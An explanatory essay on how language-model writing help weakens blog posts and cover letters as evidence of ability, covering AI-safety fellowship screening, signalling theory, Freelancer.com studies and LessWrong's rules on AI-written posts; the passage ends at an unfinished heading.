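# How AI-assisted writing weakens blog posts as evidence of a researcher's thinking

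## What a good blog post used to show about its author

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, and keep doing it as the systems become more capable. The field is young, and much of its debate happens on public forums instead of in journals. Two of these are LessWrong, a site for long essays about reasoning and AI, and the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, which belongs to a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Someone with no publications and no degree in the subject can post on either, and established researchers may read and answer the post.

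Mentors, funders and hiring managers who had never met a blog post's author came to treat the post as evidence of how well the author could think. Language models (AI systems that write text on request, such as Claude, GPT and Gemini) have weakened that evidence, because they produce fluent, orderly prose for anyone who asks. How much weaker it is depends on what readers used to get from a post.

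### Too many applicants, too few papers

MATS is a fellowship that places early-career researchers with mentors in AI alignment, transparency and security. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 cohort, according to *Stream–applicant matching*, MATS's analysis of its own selection data. The cohort had about 100 mentors, and MATS made about 120 offers. Each mentor or team runs a research group, called a stream, that ranks its own applicants.

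Programmes other than MATS are crowded too. SPAR, which also pairs newcomers with mentors, reports in *Advice for applying* that its most popular project of autumn 2025 drew 249 applications and its least popular drew five. In *Lateral Workshop applications*, Jacob writes that even a three-day workshop, for experienced professionals moving into AI safety, drew more than 700 applications for its first run. Jacob concedes that the organisers' review can never be perfect, even with domain experts helping.

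A SPAR mentor who gave each of those 249 applications five minutes would spend nearly 21 hours reading before the first interview. Five minutes is realistic for a first look, in which a reviewer may skim the long answers and open only one or two of seven listed projects.

The usual application documents don't help reviewers much. Many applicants are undergraduates, or engineers from other fields, with no papers in alignment. A CV describes projects in the applicant's own words, and some reviewers assume by default that it flatters them. In *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher*, a guide to the study of what goes on inside AI models, Neel Nanda (2025) calls references mostly useless unless they come from somebody the hiring manager knows and trusts, because referees (especially in the US) exaggerate so freely. Productivity and conscientiousness matter a great deal, but Nanda,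 who mentors a MATS stream, thinks they are very hard to test in an interview. The hiring manager in this account has little information about applicants who all have reason to oversell themselves, and so wants evidence that is hard to fake.

### What mentors and funders hoped to find

Nanda tells newcomers that public research output is "your best credential", whether it comes from a prestigious PhD programme or an unknown person working alone. MATS mentors want evidence that an applicant can learn quickly, do strong research and produce results, and MATS lists blog posts as possible evidence, alongside publications and open-source projects. SPAR tells policy applicants to gather writing samples or start a blog.

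Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, also asked candidates in 2025 to put an insightful blog post at the top of their résumé. The request appeared on its *Join the team* page, under the heading "We value direct evidence of ability". Its careers page of late 2026, *Shape how AI meets the world*, still includes the request, with "thoughtful" in place of "insightful". Anthropic, at least, has kept the practice even though AI has made posts easier to write.

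What did readers expect to learn? The most exact account comes from John Wentworth (2021), in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, which passes on a rough model from a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker that pays for such research. To win a grant, an applicant usually needed one of these:

- an application that by itself made clear that the person understood the alignment problem and had a real research strategy (this was rare);
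- a reference from somebody the fund's managers knew and trusted;
- visible online material, typically LessWrong posts, that made the same understanding and strategy clear.

Wentworth expected most newcomers to need the online material. Once the posts were up, the application took about a day's work, because the posts had already made the applicant's case.

Wentworth recommended two questions from the mathematician Richard Hamming for showing a grasp of the problem: what are the most important problems in your field, and how are you going to solve them? Wentworth guessed that a large majority of people who could answer both clearly got paid. Originality was harder to judge. Wentworth wanted authors to explain how they had arrived at an idea, including the intuitions and examples behind it, because a field without settled methods needs people who approach it from new angles. But Wentworth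 also quoted a colleague's warning that people who set out in a direction "no one else has tried" mostly end up in the most obvious one, which everyone else has tried. A reader therefore had to know the field to tell whether an idea was new. Such a reader could also get some hint of the author's research taste, or judgement about which problems, hypotheses and experiments are worth pursuing.

A good post's argument also showed how its author thought. According to *How to be an AI safety research engineer*, people get jobs from posting on LessWrong because readers quickly form an intuition about how the author thinks, which makes the author easier to work with. Twenty unpaid posts written steadily in the evenings also suggested that a beginner would keep working without a supervisor. Some hiring managers have invited people to apply based on such writing alone.

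All of this is advice from people who chose or coached applicants. They knew what they looked for, but they did not compare how people who wrote good posts later turned out with how everyone else did.

### A signal, a sample of work, a piece of testimony

A reader can use the same post in three ways, and AI help damages them to different degrees.

In economics, a **signal** is something an assessor can observe and uses to infer a quality that nobody can see directly, such as reasoning ability. A **costly signal** is informative because weak candidates find it harder or more expensive to produce than strong ones do. A mentor who skims a careful 4,000-word argument and thinks "somebody who couldn't reason would never have finished this" is using the post as a costly signal, and barely needs to follow the argument. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025), a study of the impressions people form from written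 messages, draws on earlier work for three qualities that make a signal look costly: it is hard to fake, others can verify it, and the sender sacrifices something to send it. The study argues that generative AI may undermine all three. Verification suffers because readers can find traces of plagiarism and ghostwriting, but when the study appeared they generally had no reliable way to tell whether a model had written a message, or how much of it.

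A post can also be a sample of work. Alignment researchers design experiments, write up results and argue about what the results mean, so a post in which the author does those things is a small piece of the job. Anthropic's phrase about direct evidence of ability fits this use. A brilliant analysis is still brilliant if a strong researcher wrote it in twenty minutes, but the reader has to know whose work it is. If a model chose the structure, found the objections and wrote the paragraphs, the post is a sample of the model's work, plus whatever the author added by prompting and selecting. That addition may be considerable, and an employer may even want that skill, but nobody can identify it from the finished text.

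**Testimony** is a statement in which a person vouches for what they believe and which others can question them about. Who stands behind the words matters more than who typed them. In a column for Knowledge at Wharton, the economist Judd Kessler argues that a former employer may draft a letter of recommendation with AI, as long as the employer stands by its content and is willing to act as a reference. Employers take this kind of vouching seriously. When Kessler and Sara Heller gave randomly chosen young workers a short letter from their summer-job supervisor, employment in that group rose by 4.5% over the next year. People disagree about whether an author can vouch in the same way for AI-written prose about the author's own thinking.

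### Why only strong candidates used to bother

The view of a blog post as a costly signal has a precise theory behind it. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked how an employer who cannot observe ability before hiring could still learn something from features that applicants can change, such as education. Spence called these features "signals". The key assumption is that a signal costs able applicants less, whether in time, mental strain or money. If it cost everyone the same, everyone would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing. A person may also study, or blog, for its own sake and still send the signal.

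Suppose a good blog post improves its author's chance at a fellowship or a job, and that this benefit is worth 10 units of effort. Writing the post takes a strong candidate 4 units. It takes a weak candidate 15, because they struggle with every paragraph and keep discovering that the argument doesn't work. Language models then reduce the effort to 1 unit for the strong candidate and 2 for the weak one.

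| Candidate | Benefit | Cost | Net gain | Writes the post? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, without AI | 10 | 4 | 6 | Yes |
| Weak, without AI | 10 | 15 | −5 | No |
| Strong, with AI | 10 | 1 | 9 | Yes |
| Weak, with AI | 10 | 2 | 8 | Yes |

Without AI, the mere existence of the post identifies a strong author. With AI everybody writes, and the existence of a post distinguishes nobody.

In the last two rows, the weak candidate's cost is still twice the strong one's, so Spence's assumption about costs holds. The signal has collapsed anyway, because separation also requires the benefit to lie between the two costs, so that writing is worthwhile only for the strong candidate. The benefit of 10 lies between 4 and 15 but exceeds both 1 and 2.

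Spence's example has the same structure. Each worker in one group is worth 1 to the employer, and *y* units of education cost that worker *y*. Each worker in a more able group is worth 2, and the same education costs *y*/2. The employer offers a wage of 2 to anyone with at least *y*\* units and a wage of 1 to everyone else. The less able workers get no education if 1 > 2 − *y*\*, and the more able workers get *y*\* units if 2 − *y*\*/2 > 1. Both conditions hold whenever *y*\* is between 1 and 2. Hiring results then keep confirming the employer's belief that educated workers are better, even though education in this example makes nobody more productive.

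Assessors can respond by requiring more posts. Suppose that with AI a post takes a strong candidate 1 unit of effort and a weak one 2, and the reward is still worth 10. Eight posts then take strong candidates 8 units and weak ones 16, so only the strong will comply. (Any number from six to nine works.) This is one reason to give weight to a long record of posts, but it has drawbacks. Strong candidates now spend 8 units where they used to spend 4, and an assessor with five minutes has eight posts to look at. It also depends on posts still taking weak candidates twice as much effort. If a model does nearly all the work for both groups, the effort converges and no number of posts separates them. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, start from the same worry, that easier writing weakens written applications as a costly signal, and estimate the damage in a real job market.

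Assessors are also slow to update their beliefs. In Spence's account, employers form their beliefs from people they have already hired, and revise those beliefs as new recruits show what they can do. A mentor who learned what to infer from a good post in 2021 will keep overrating polished posts until enough of the people who wrote them turn out to be weaker than expected.

### The same loss as a probability

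Real candidates never divided as neatly as those in the table. Posts were always imperfect evidence, because some excellent researchers write badly or never post, and some weak ones write well. Readers also couldn't tell how much a friend or supervisor had contributed to the draft.

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, copes with this sort of leakiness. For a polished post it reads:

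P(strong, given a post) = P(post, given strong) × P(strong) ÷ P(post)

In a hypothetical pool of 100 candidates, 20 are strong. Before AI, 60% of the strong candidates and 10% of the weak ones write a polished post, which makes 12 posts from strong candidates and 8 from weak ones. The author of a polished post therefore has a 60% chance (12 in 20) of being strong, compared with 20% for the whole pool.

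If AI raises the rate of polished posts to 80% for strong candidates and 50% for weak ones, the 20 strong candidates produce 16 polished posts and the 80 weak ones produce 40. The chance that a polished post has a strong author is then 16 out of 56, or about 29%. That is still above the 20% base rate, but not by enough to justify awarding a fellowship place.

The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two rates, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio. In this example, it fell from 6 to 1.6. The evidence got weaker even though strong candidates write polished posts more often than before, because the weak candidates' rate rose fivefold.

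Before AI, 8 of the 80 candidates without a polished post were strong, or 10%. Afterwards, 4 of 44 are, or about 9%. Lacking a polished post therefore counts against a candidate about as much as before, but having one counts for much less. An assessor who rejects everyone without a polished post now loses 4 strong candidates instead of 8, which helps good thinkers who struggle with prose. However, the assessor is left with 56 polished posts instead of 20.

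### What AI help changes least

A language model has more trouble supplying some features of a post than it has supplying polish, so an assessor who wants to get back to the old 60% can look at those features. The assessor has to check each one separately rather than take it on trust.

A model can write a convincing paragraph about an experiment that nobody ran, so an author's account of their own experiment is weak evidence without the raw outputs. The assessor can ask for those outputs, redo one of the plots, and ask what went wrong along the way, which someone who ran the experiment can nearly always answer.

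Code also gives reviewers some evidence about an applicant. Some reviewers already prefer a repository to a CV entry, and a project page with the main plot at the top lets them see within a minute that the applicant got some results. Running the code shows that it works, but not that the applicant understands it, since Nanda tells newcomers to make language models a core part of how they write code, and sensible applicants will have taken the advice. To check understanding, the assessor has to ask the applicant to explain a design choice or change something in the code on the spot.

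A dated record over years is harder to manufacture after the fact. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so it cannot have helped with posts from 2019 to 2021. The dates need checking, because authors can alter the dates on their own sites; a forum's timestamp or a copy in a web archive is safer. In later posts, a reader can look for whether the author dropped an idea that failed or made a forecast that came true. Sadly, newcomers have the least of this evidence to show, and they are the people for whom a blog post mattered most.

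Replies to critics may be the most telling part of a post, though they are often in the comments underneath. A critic raises something the author did not plan for, and the author answers it, concedes it or flounders. But an author with a day to reply can paste the objection into a model. A live conversation mostly prevents this, and so can a **work test**, which is a set task, usually timed, that resembles the work a candidate would do.

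In the Bayes example, suppose that 60% of the strong authors and 10% of the weak ones can defend their polished post in a ten-minute conversation. Of the 56 authors, about 10 strong ones and 4 weak ones pass, so a candidate who passes has a 71% chance of being strong. That is higher than the 60% chance a polished post used to indicate, but the assessor needs more than nine hours of conversations to reach it, compared with a few minutes of reading before.

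## Job applications on Freelancer.com before and after ChatGPT

Freelancer.com is a website where employers post small digital tasks, such as building a web page, and freelancers from all over the world apply to do them. Each applicant names a price (a bid) and writes a short letter. The employer also sees the applicant's country, ratings and past reviews. The company stores almost every click, so economists could compare the market before and after language models arrived and estimate how much less informative the letters had become.

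Galdin and Silbert studied about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets between $30 and $250 on Freelancer.com from January 2021 to July 2024. About 212,000 people sent 2.7 million applications for these jobs. ChatGPT was released roughly halfway through this period. In April 2023, Freelancer.com gave members on its more expensive plans a button that writes an application letter from the job description and the member's profile. Employers can't see which applicants used it.

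### Scoring a letter for tailoring

An applicant can send one letter to fifty employers, or can read each job description and write about that job. Tailoring is the extent to which a letter deals with the particular job, and Galdin and Silbert measured it with a language model, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. The model marked each letter 0, 1 or 2 on nine questions. Five concern tailoring: whether the applicant read the details, avoided boilerplate, understood the goal, understood how hard the task was, and showed initiative. The other four concern general quality: relevant skills, relevant experience, grammar and a professional tone. Tailoring counts double:

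score = 18/28 × (2 × tailoring marks + general marks)

A letter can earn up to 10 tailoring marks and 8 general ones, so scores run from 0 to 18. A letter that is more than 96% identical to another by the same person gets no tailoring marks.

On a small sample, a language model's marks for the letters differed from a human reader's no more than two human readers' marks differed from each other. This helps address the concern that the grading is circular, since language models may have written some of the letters.

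### What employers would pay for tailoring

| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Mean applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Median length of a letter | 79 words | 104 words |
| Mean tailoring score (0 to 18) | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Value to employers of one standard deviation of tailoring | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Rise in the chance of a five-star finish, per point of tailoring | 1.6 percentage points | 0.3 (not distinguishable from zero) |

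The last three "after" figures come from jobs posted after 26 March 2024, when employers and freelancers had had nearly a year to get used to the button.

The dollar figures show how far an applicant would have to cut the bid to improve the chance of being picked by as much as one standard deviation of extra tailoring would. Galdin and Silbert estimated them with a statistical model of which applicant each employer picked, given the tailoring of the applicants' letters and their price, reputation, country and time of arrival. Before ChatGPT the figure was $25.67, and the average winning bid was $113. The calculation uses only the applications that employers probably looked at, about 12 per job before ChatGPT and 17 after.

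The drop to $14.85 is a fall of 42%, but this understates the change because the figures are per standard deviation. Scores spread out after ChatGPT because some applicants used AI and others didn't, so a standard deviation covered more points on the scale. The effect of each point of tailoring on hiring fell by about 65%.

Employers reacted within months. In the earlier period, applications that scored three points higher on tailoring were 30% to 40% more likely to win the job. That advantage began to shrink after ChatGPT appeared and was down to about 10% after the button was introduced.

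Before ChatGPT, good English alone was worth little on Freelancer.com. When Galdin and Silbert scored the two groups of questions separately, a standard deviation on the five tailoring questions was then worth about $27, while a standard deviation on the four general ones, which include grammar and tone, was worth less than $7. So AI made it easy to give the appearance of having thought about an employer's particular problem, which employers had valued far more than polish.

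### The letter as evidence of effort

A letter applying for a $100 website job doesn't show how well the applicant designs websites, but Galdin and Silbert argue that employers valued tailored letters as a sign of effort. They measured effort as the time between an applicant's first click on the job page and applying, which averaged 1.47 minutes before ChatGPT. The same person wrote a more tailored letter when they spent longer on it, so the link between time and tailoring isn't just because careful people write better. Among applicants who got the job, those who had spent longer applying were more likely to finish it with a five-star rating. When Galdin and Silbert compared workers who had spent equal time applying, the link between tailoring and finishing with a five-star rating shrank by about 41%.

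When applicants used the button, the letters they spent more time on were less tailored, the reverse of the earlier pattern. Even these slower letters were more tailored on average than letters from before ChatGPT that had taken as long. Time spent still predicted finishing the job with a five-star rating almost as well as it had before. Conscientious workers still did better work, but employers could no longer identify them from their letters.

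The evidence from ratings is weaker than the evidence from hiring decisions. Only applicants who were hired have ratings, and an employer who hires somebody despite a dull letter presumably saw something else in them. The estimate for the period after ChatGPT also rests on 1,659 hires, compared with 8,185 before. But the top of its 95% range is about 0.8 percentage points per point of tailoring, half the earlier estimate, so the smaller sample can't explain the whole decline.

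### The simulated market without letters

These findings don't establish that employers ended up with worse workers. To investigate that, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market in the tradition of Spence. Each simulated worker has an ability and a cost of doing the job, and chooses a bid and how much effort to put into the letter. They fitted the model to the data from before ChatGPT. Then they removed only the letters, so simulated employers had to choose by price, reputation and the other visible facts.

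In the simulation, employers hire workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. This result comes mainly from two estimates. Visible facts such as reputation account for only about 3% of the variation in ability, so they are a poor replacement for the letters. Able workers also tend to have somewhat higher costs (the correlation is 0.19), and without letters employers choose more on price. The hiring rate falls most, by 24%, for able workers who can't afford to bid low. Employers are about as well off as before, because the workers they hire are less able but cost around 5% less.

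The 19% and 14% figures describe a simulated market in which letters carry no information, whereas real employers on Freelancer.com in 2024 still gave tailoring some weight. Galdin and Silbert had no test scores, so they used the model to infer each worker's ability from how the worker bid and how long they spent applying. If time spent applying is a poor measure of effort, the simulated losses are inaccurate too. The direction of the effect seems believable to the extent that the observed results are, but its size depends on the model.

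### Workers with and without the button

A before-and-after comparison is weaker because other things also changed. Language models may have altered which jobs employers outsourced, or who applied. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) partly avoids this problem by using the fact that only members on certain plans had the AI writing button. Its data cover 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs between January and September 2023.

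The method, called difference-in-differences, takes the change over time among workers with access and subtracts the change over the same months among workers without it. Anything that affected both groups equally, such as a seasonal dip in jobs, cancels out. But GPT-4 appeared a month before the button, and the two groups may have adopted it differently, since the workers with access were much more active and had better reputations. Cui and colleagues therefore have to assume that GPT-4's effect had stabilized within that month.

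They measured tailoring more simply than Galdin and Silbert did, by counting the distinctive words that a letter shares with the job description. For a job about horizontal scrolling on a website, a sample AI letter that mostly repeated the brief scored 0.541 on a scale from 0 to 1. A sloppily written human letter that ended "Plz chat now bro!" scored 0.339 because it mentioned the task. A fluent human letter promising "24/7 communication" scored 0.001.

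Access to the button raised tailoring by 0.16 standard deviations. Many people with access rarely used it, and the estimated effect of using it was 1.31 standard deviations. Workers who had previously written generic letters gained the most.

Callbacks, meaning private chats that an employer starts with an applicant, rose by 5.2% among workers with access, from a base of about 7 in 100 applications. Cui and colleagues call this result suggestive, which seems right, because it disappears if one allows the two groups to have diverged as much after the launch as they had before it.

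The evidence about the market as a whole is much firmer. After the launch, the link between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52%, and the link between tailoring and job offers vanished. Only about 17% of letters in that period came from the button, so a minority of users was enough to make tailoring less valuable for others. Among letters written without the button, the link to callbacks still fell by 36%. Some of those applicants may have used ChatGPT in another window, which Cui and colleagues can't see, but tailoring probably became less valuable even for people who wrote their own letters.

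Employers who had hired on the site shortly before the launch, and so had seen what letters were usually like then, discounted tailoring by 51%, against 29% for other employers. Employers also gave more weight to reputation, whose link to callbacks grew by 22%. That figure deserves less trust than the fall in tailoring's link to callbacks. In the first version of the paper, from September 2025, Cui and colleagues put the growth at only 5%, while they put the fall at 51%, almost the same as in the revision of November 2026.

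Interviews, hires, completed jobs and wages didn't visibly change. This is mostly consistent with the losses in Galdin and Silbert's simulation, where the total number of hires also barely changes but different workers get hired. Cui and colleagues have no measure of ability, so they can't check whether the same happened on Freelancer.com. They didn't find the 5% fall in wages that the simulation predicted. Five months may have been too short, or letters and reviews together may still have carried enough information to prevent the fall.

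### Can editing become the new signal?

Cui and colleagues also measured how long workers took between pressing the button and sending the letter. Workers sent more than 75% of AI letters within a minute. When the same worker spent about three minutes longer than usual (one standard deviation), the chance of an offer was 0.29 percentage points higher. That is a big difference, given that only 0.44% of AI-assisted applications led to an offer.

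This seems to clash with Galdin and Silbert's finding that time spent on AI letters went with *lower* tailoring scores. A plausible explanation is that the button's draft already repeats the job description about as much as is useful. Somebody who edits the draft then replaces some of the repetition with something else, perhaps a relevant past project or a real question about the task. An employer could notice the improvement even if neither measure of tailoring captures it. Neither paper tests this explanation.

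If that's right, editing could partly replace writing as a signal of a worker's ability. Employers can't observe editing time, so they would have to recognise its effects in the text. Editing would also have to take less effort for better workers. There is a hint of this in the data, since people who wrote well-tailored letters before the AI tool existed spent longer revising its drafts. But Cui and colleagues warn against treating the link between editing time and offers as causal. Workers may spend longer on applications for jobs that suit them, which they would have been more likely to win anyway. A later tool could also do the editing.

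### Letters that improved without winning interviews

*Labor market signals* (Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in the Netherlands on how AI help changes the letter itself, which the Freelancer.com studies can't show. The researchers gave 137 students an hour to write a cover letter for an entry-level job at Philips, PwC, Rabobank or VodafoneZiggo. Only a randomly chosen group could use ChatGPT 3.5. Recruiters from the four firms then graded the letters without knowing about the two groups.

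ChatGPT raised the grades by more than 0.2 standard deviations, and weaker applicants gained most. But the recruiters were no more inclined to invite the ChatGPT group to an interview. They cared mainly about motivation and clarity, and neither improved. The students repeatedly asked ChatGPT for help with the paragraph on their motivation, but it improved only the standard parts, such as introductions and conclusions. It cut grammatical mistakes by 39% but used longer words, and the recruiters found the result no clearer.

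In a second experiment, Abbas Nejad and colleagues showed some of these letters to 401 recruiters, who did no better than chance at telling which applicants had access to ChatGPT. Telling them didn't change their average ratings, but they thought more highly of the best letters when they knew a person had written them unaided. So a good writer who avoids AI could benefit from being able to prove it, which is difficult if readers can't tell.

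The finding about motivation is limited to a single free model from spring 2024, and applicants in 2026 have much stronger ones. The recruiters also only rated how likely they were to invite an applicant, which takes less commitment than actually inviting one. The more durable lesson is probably that AI help weakens a text as evidence only in the parts that readers were using.

### When AI help makes screening better

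All the evidence so far points towards losses, but theory doesn't require them. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, work out when AI help would make assessors more accurate. In their model the quality of a pitch is

quality = effort + expertise + AI boost + noise

where the AI boost differs from person to person. Everybody in the model chooses the same effort, so effort doesn't help to tell people apart. What matters is whether experts or non-experts get the bigger boost, which the covariance between expertise and boost captures. The assessor's average squared error, as a share of the variance of expertise, is 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between expertise and the quality of the pitch.

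Suppose, purely for illustration, that expertise and noise each have a variance of 1, and the AI boost has a variance of 0.25.

| Situation | Covariance of expertise and boost | Assessor's average error |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 0.50 |
| AI helps non-experts more | −0.25 | 0.68 |
| AI helps both equally on average | 0 | 0.56 |
| AI helps experts more | 0.25 | 0.43 |

The third row is worth a second look. Even if AI favours neither group, it does some harm, because individuals differ in how much they get out of it for reasons that have nothing to do with expertise. If everyone got precisely the same boost, an informed assessor could subtract it and lose nothing. (In principle a huge advantage for non-experts would help assessors as well, since they could then treat a brilliant pitch as a bad sign.)

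Cowgill and colleagues tested the model with job candidates and entrepreneurs. According to Columbia Business School's *AI's Wrench in the Job Application Process* (2025), more than 1,100 people each wrote two pitches in a field they knew and two in a field they didn't, using ChatGPT for one of each pair. Over 800 evaluators, including hiring managers and investors, then tried to tell who had expertise in the field. The researchers knew the right answer, which is a big advantage over the Freelancer.com data.

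When senders could use ChatGPT, evaluators' errors rose by 4% to 9%, and their demand for costlier checks, such as background investigations, rose by 6% to 9%. Non-experts gained slightly more from AI than experts did, though the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.072). Among people from non-English-speaking countries, AI instead mostly helped experts convey what they knew, and evaluators became more accurate.

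The 4% to 9% rise in errors reflects how often (and how badly) assessors get a person wrong, while the 52% fall is in the weight employers give to one feature of a letter, its tailoring. The two figures therefore can't be compared directly. An employer can stop considering tailoring altogether and make only slightly worse choices if tailoring was a modest part of the evidence. Unlike employers on Freelancer.com, the evaluators in the experiment also knew whether AI had been available.

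### From a 79-word letter to an alignment post

Much of the Freelancer.com result depends on how little those letters contained. Galdin and Silbert assume that a text people typically produce in under two minutes has no intrinsic information about ability. The letters were informative only because better workers chose to put more effort into them, so they stopped being informative once writing them took no effort. An alignment post contains an argument, and a reader who knows the field can find a step that doesn't follow or an experiment that doesn't support its conclusion, whether a person or a model wrote it. That is a good reason not to apply the 52% or the 65% to blog posts.

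It only helps readers who check, though. A mentor with five minutes for each application is in much the same position as an employer with 63 letters for a website job. Even a careful reader still has to find out whose argument it is. All four studies also used tools from 2023 and 2024, which could fill in a short letter, whereas current models can draft the whole post, including its replies to objections.

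Alignment newcomers are also worse off than freelancers in what assessors can use instead of writing. Employers on Freelancer.com could rely on years of star ratings once the letters stopped being useful. Cui and colleagues expect more harm in markets without such a substitute, and mention first-time job seekers in particular. In alignment, the closest substitute is a recommendation from somebody the assessor already trusts. If mentors respond as the freelance employers did, they will give these recommendations more weight, which will disadvantage newcomers.

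Employers don't interview ten people for a $100 task, but a mentor is choosing someone to work with for months and can spend more time assessing each applicant. For more valuable jobs, Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* suggests live conversations and perhaps live tests. Galdin also proposes there hiring someone for the first 10% of a job before committing to the rest.

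The result for non-English-speaking countries may matter more for alignment than for web design. Some people who understand alignment write about it in a second or third language, and readers may have mistaken their clumsy English for poor thinking. AI help could make their posts better evidence of their thinking than before. Whether that outweighs the help AI gives to people who write fluent English but have no ideas to contribute depends on who is posting, and none of these studies looked at long technical arguments.

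## LessWrong's and the EA Forum's rules on AI-written posts

LessWrong and the EA Forum, where many alignment newcomers publish, have made rules about AI-written text, whereas Freelancer.com added an AI writing tool and left employers to judge how useful the cover letters still were. An assessor who knows the forums' rules can tell what checks a post had to pass before it appeared and what the absence of an AI label means.

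Readers on both forums vote on posts, and a post's total score, called karma, helps determine how prominently it appears. LessWrong is the stricter of the two, and its moderators review newcomers' contributions before they appear. *New User's Guide to LessWrong* says the site tries to maintain a culture uncommon among web forums.

### LessWrong in 2025: a minute of work per 50 words

LessWrong adopted its first policy, *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*, on 24 March 2025, after moderators noticed more and more posts and comments that looked at least partly AI-written. Established users could have a model help with writing or research, but they had to add significant value of their own and vouch for everything in the result. As a rough guideline, authors who used AI help had to:

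- spend at least one minute per 50 words, which is enough to read the text several times and edit it heavily;
- leave out any information that they couldn't verify, hadn't verified or didn't understand;
- avoid the stereotypical style of an AI assistant.

The guideline comes to 80 minutes for a 4,000-word post. This restores some of the effort that AI removes, but it is an unusual cost in Spence's terms because it is the same for strong and weak authors. Nobody else can see whether an author spent the time.

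The minimum makes more sense as a courtesy to readers. The essayist Gwern had argued for a similar policy in *LLM Acceptable-Use Policy* in 2024, on the grounds that writing a comment should never take much less effort than reading it. Readers can paste a question into a chatbot themselves, so an author who posts the answer unimproved gives them nothing and wastes the time they spend reading it. Gwern wanted authors to check that the references existed and supported the text, and that a model's edits were improvements.

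Authors could also put unedited AI text in a collapsible section, as long as they labelled it and the post made sense without it. They could quote poor AI text to discuss it.

In the discussion under the policy, a moderator reported four or five AI-written submissions a day and thought they were clearly much worse than the human-written ones. Later, before the rules changed again, a moderator put the number at about a dozen a day and linked to twelve from the previous twelve hours. The moderators spent 5 to 15 minutes a day skimming and rejecting such posts. Finding the ones with a good idea would have taken hours. Twelve a day is about 360 a month, and the site accepted 507 posts in February 2026, so obvious AI text had become a large share of submissions.

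With established users, enforcement depended on what a moderator happened to notice. One lawyer used a model to edit a post about law and AI, which became the second most upvoted post of its week. A moderator commented publicly that the post was at the very edge of what LessWrong would accept, partly because its popularity might encourage others to write the same way. The lawyer replied that a model had only edited the text, and pointed to another well-known author who had also used AI. The moderator hadn't noticed any AI in that author's post and took this as a sign that the post was acceptable. When the lawyer asked for a clear written standard, the moderator explained that LessWrong mostly decides case by case and had written its policy largely for flagrant cases, such as pasted ChatGPT sessions.

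### The March 2026 revision

In March 2026 the moderators replaced most of these rules. They admitted in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* that forbidding the AI style had been a "de-facto ban on LLM use". They had enforced it fairly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on everyone else. They justified the new rules by arguing that AI-written text misleads readers about what its author believes, even when every statement in it is true.

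Authors now have to label "LLM output", which the moderators define as follows:

| Counts as LLM output | Does not count |
|---|---|
| Text written entirely by a model | Text by a person that a model lightly edited |
| Text by a person that a model substantially edited | Text by a person who used a model to find or develop the facts, arguments or examples |
| Text by a model that a person then edited | Code |

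Under the 2025 guideline, authors could post a model's draft if they edited it for long enough. Since March 2026, a model's draft counts as LLM output no matter how long a person edits it. But established users can now publish as much AI text as they like if they label it, which is why one moderator called the new policy almost strictly more permissive. Some users still read it as a ban. Both sides have a point, because the rules became looser for labelled text and stricter for unlabelled text.

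The distinction between light and substantial editing is the hardest to apply. In a footnote on "substantially", the moderators say they will know it when they see it. In the discussion, LessWrong administrator Oliver Habryka wrote that a model may suggest changes to a few scattered sentences, but the text needs a label if the model rewrites several sentences in a row or adds paragraphs. Authors may also let a model transcribe their dictation or suggest moving a section. Copying whole phrases from a conversation with a model makes the text count as LLM output, but picking up a useful term doesn't.

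The label is a content block, a marked stretch of text with the model's name at the top. At launch, the block had a different font and small marks at its beginning and end, which many readers missed. One reader nearly complained that the announcement broke its own rule, because they hadn't realised that its AI-written passage was in a block. Another, who follows the site through a feed reader, saw no formatting at all. Habryka had kept the design unobtrusive so that authors wouldn't avoid using it. One moderator would have preferred blocks to look like quotations, so that people who skim don't mistake them for the main text. A mentor with five minutes per applicant has to skim, and could easily credit an applicant with a paragraph that was properly labelled as Claude's.

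LessWrong's moderators enforce the rule with an AI-text detector. The site already automatically rejected new users' posts that scored above a threshold. The moderators extended automatic rejection to approved users, whose posts go live without review, and lowered the threshold. The detector ignores text inside content blocks. The 2025 rules for autonomous AI agents still apply, so an agent normally needs a human collaborator who vouches for the post and whose account is its main author.

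### A first post is like a job application

The rules are stricter for new users. The 2025 policy barred first-time writers from using any AI text in their submissions. The revised policy lets them use content blocks, but the moderators warn that they are unlikely to approve a new user's post that consists substantially of AI text.

LessWrong's guidance for new members compares a first post to a university application, and a moderator compared it to a job application in the 2026 discussion. Moderators look for a clear main point in the opening paragraphs, sound reasoning and answers to existing counterarguments, and a MATS mentor would look for much the same things.

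When the moderators reject a post as suspected AI text, they invite the author to message them and convince them that the author is a real person. LessWrong also publishes many of its rejections with the reasons. In *A letter to the editor*, a new member describes reading these to learn what was unacceptable, and being surprised by how many posts the moderators had rejected as suspected AI text. One commenter replied that the policy was in practice about quality, and that nobody minded skilful use of AI. Another expected the coming revision of the policy to end this tolerance.

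One newcomer complained that the moderators had rejected their first post, about the inner workings of language models, mainly because it *resembled* AI writing. The newcomer argued that polished prose can get original ideas thrown out before anyone has evaluated them. The moderators rejected the complaint too, saying it relied on AI. An outsider can't tell whether either decision was right. A non-native speaker with a TOEFL score above 90 said it's hard for someone working in a second language to write the clear, polished English the site expects without sounding like an AI.

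LessWrong's high bar may also put off some of the people it would most like to hear from. One user predicted that comparing a first post to an application would make newcomers revise for too long or discard good ideas. A moderator also worried that such warnings would deter the most scrupulous readers, who probably write better posts anyway. A week after the warning went up, the number of submissions had not obviously fallen. Still, a strong candidate may have no posts on LessWrong because they took its instructions seriously.

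### Objections to LessWrong's rules

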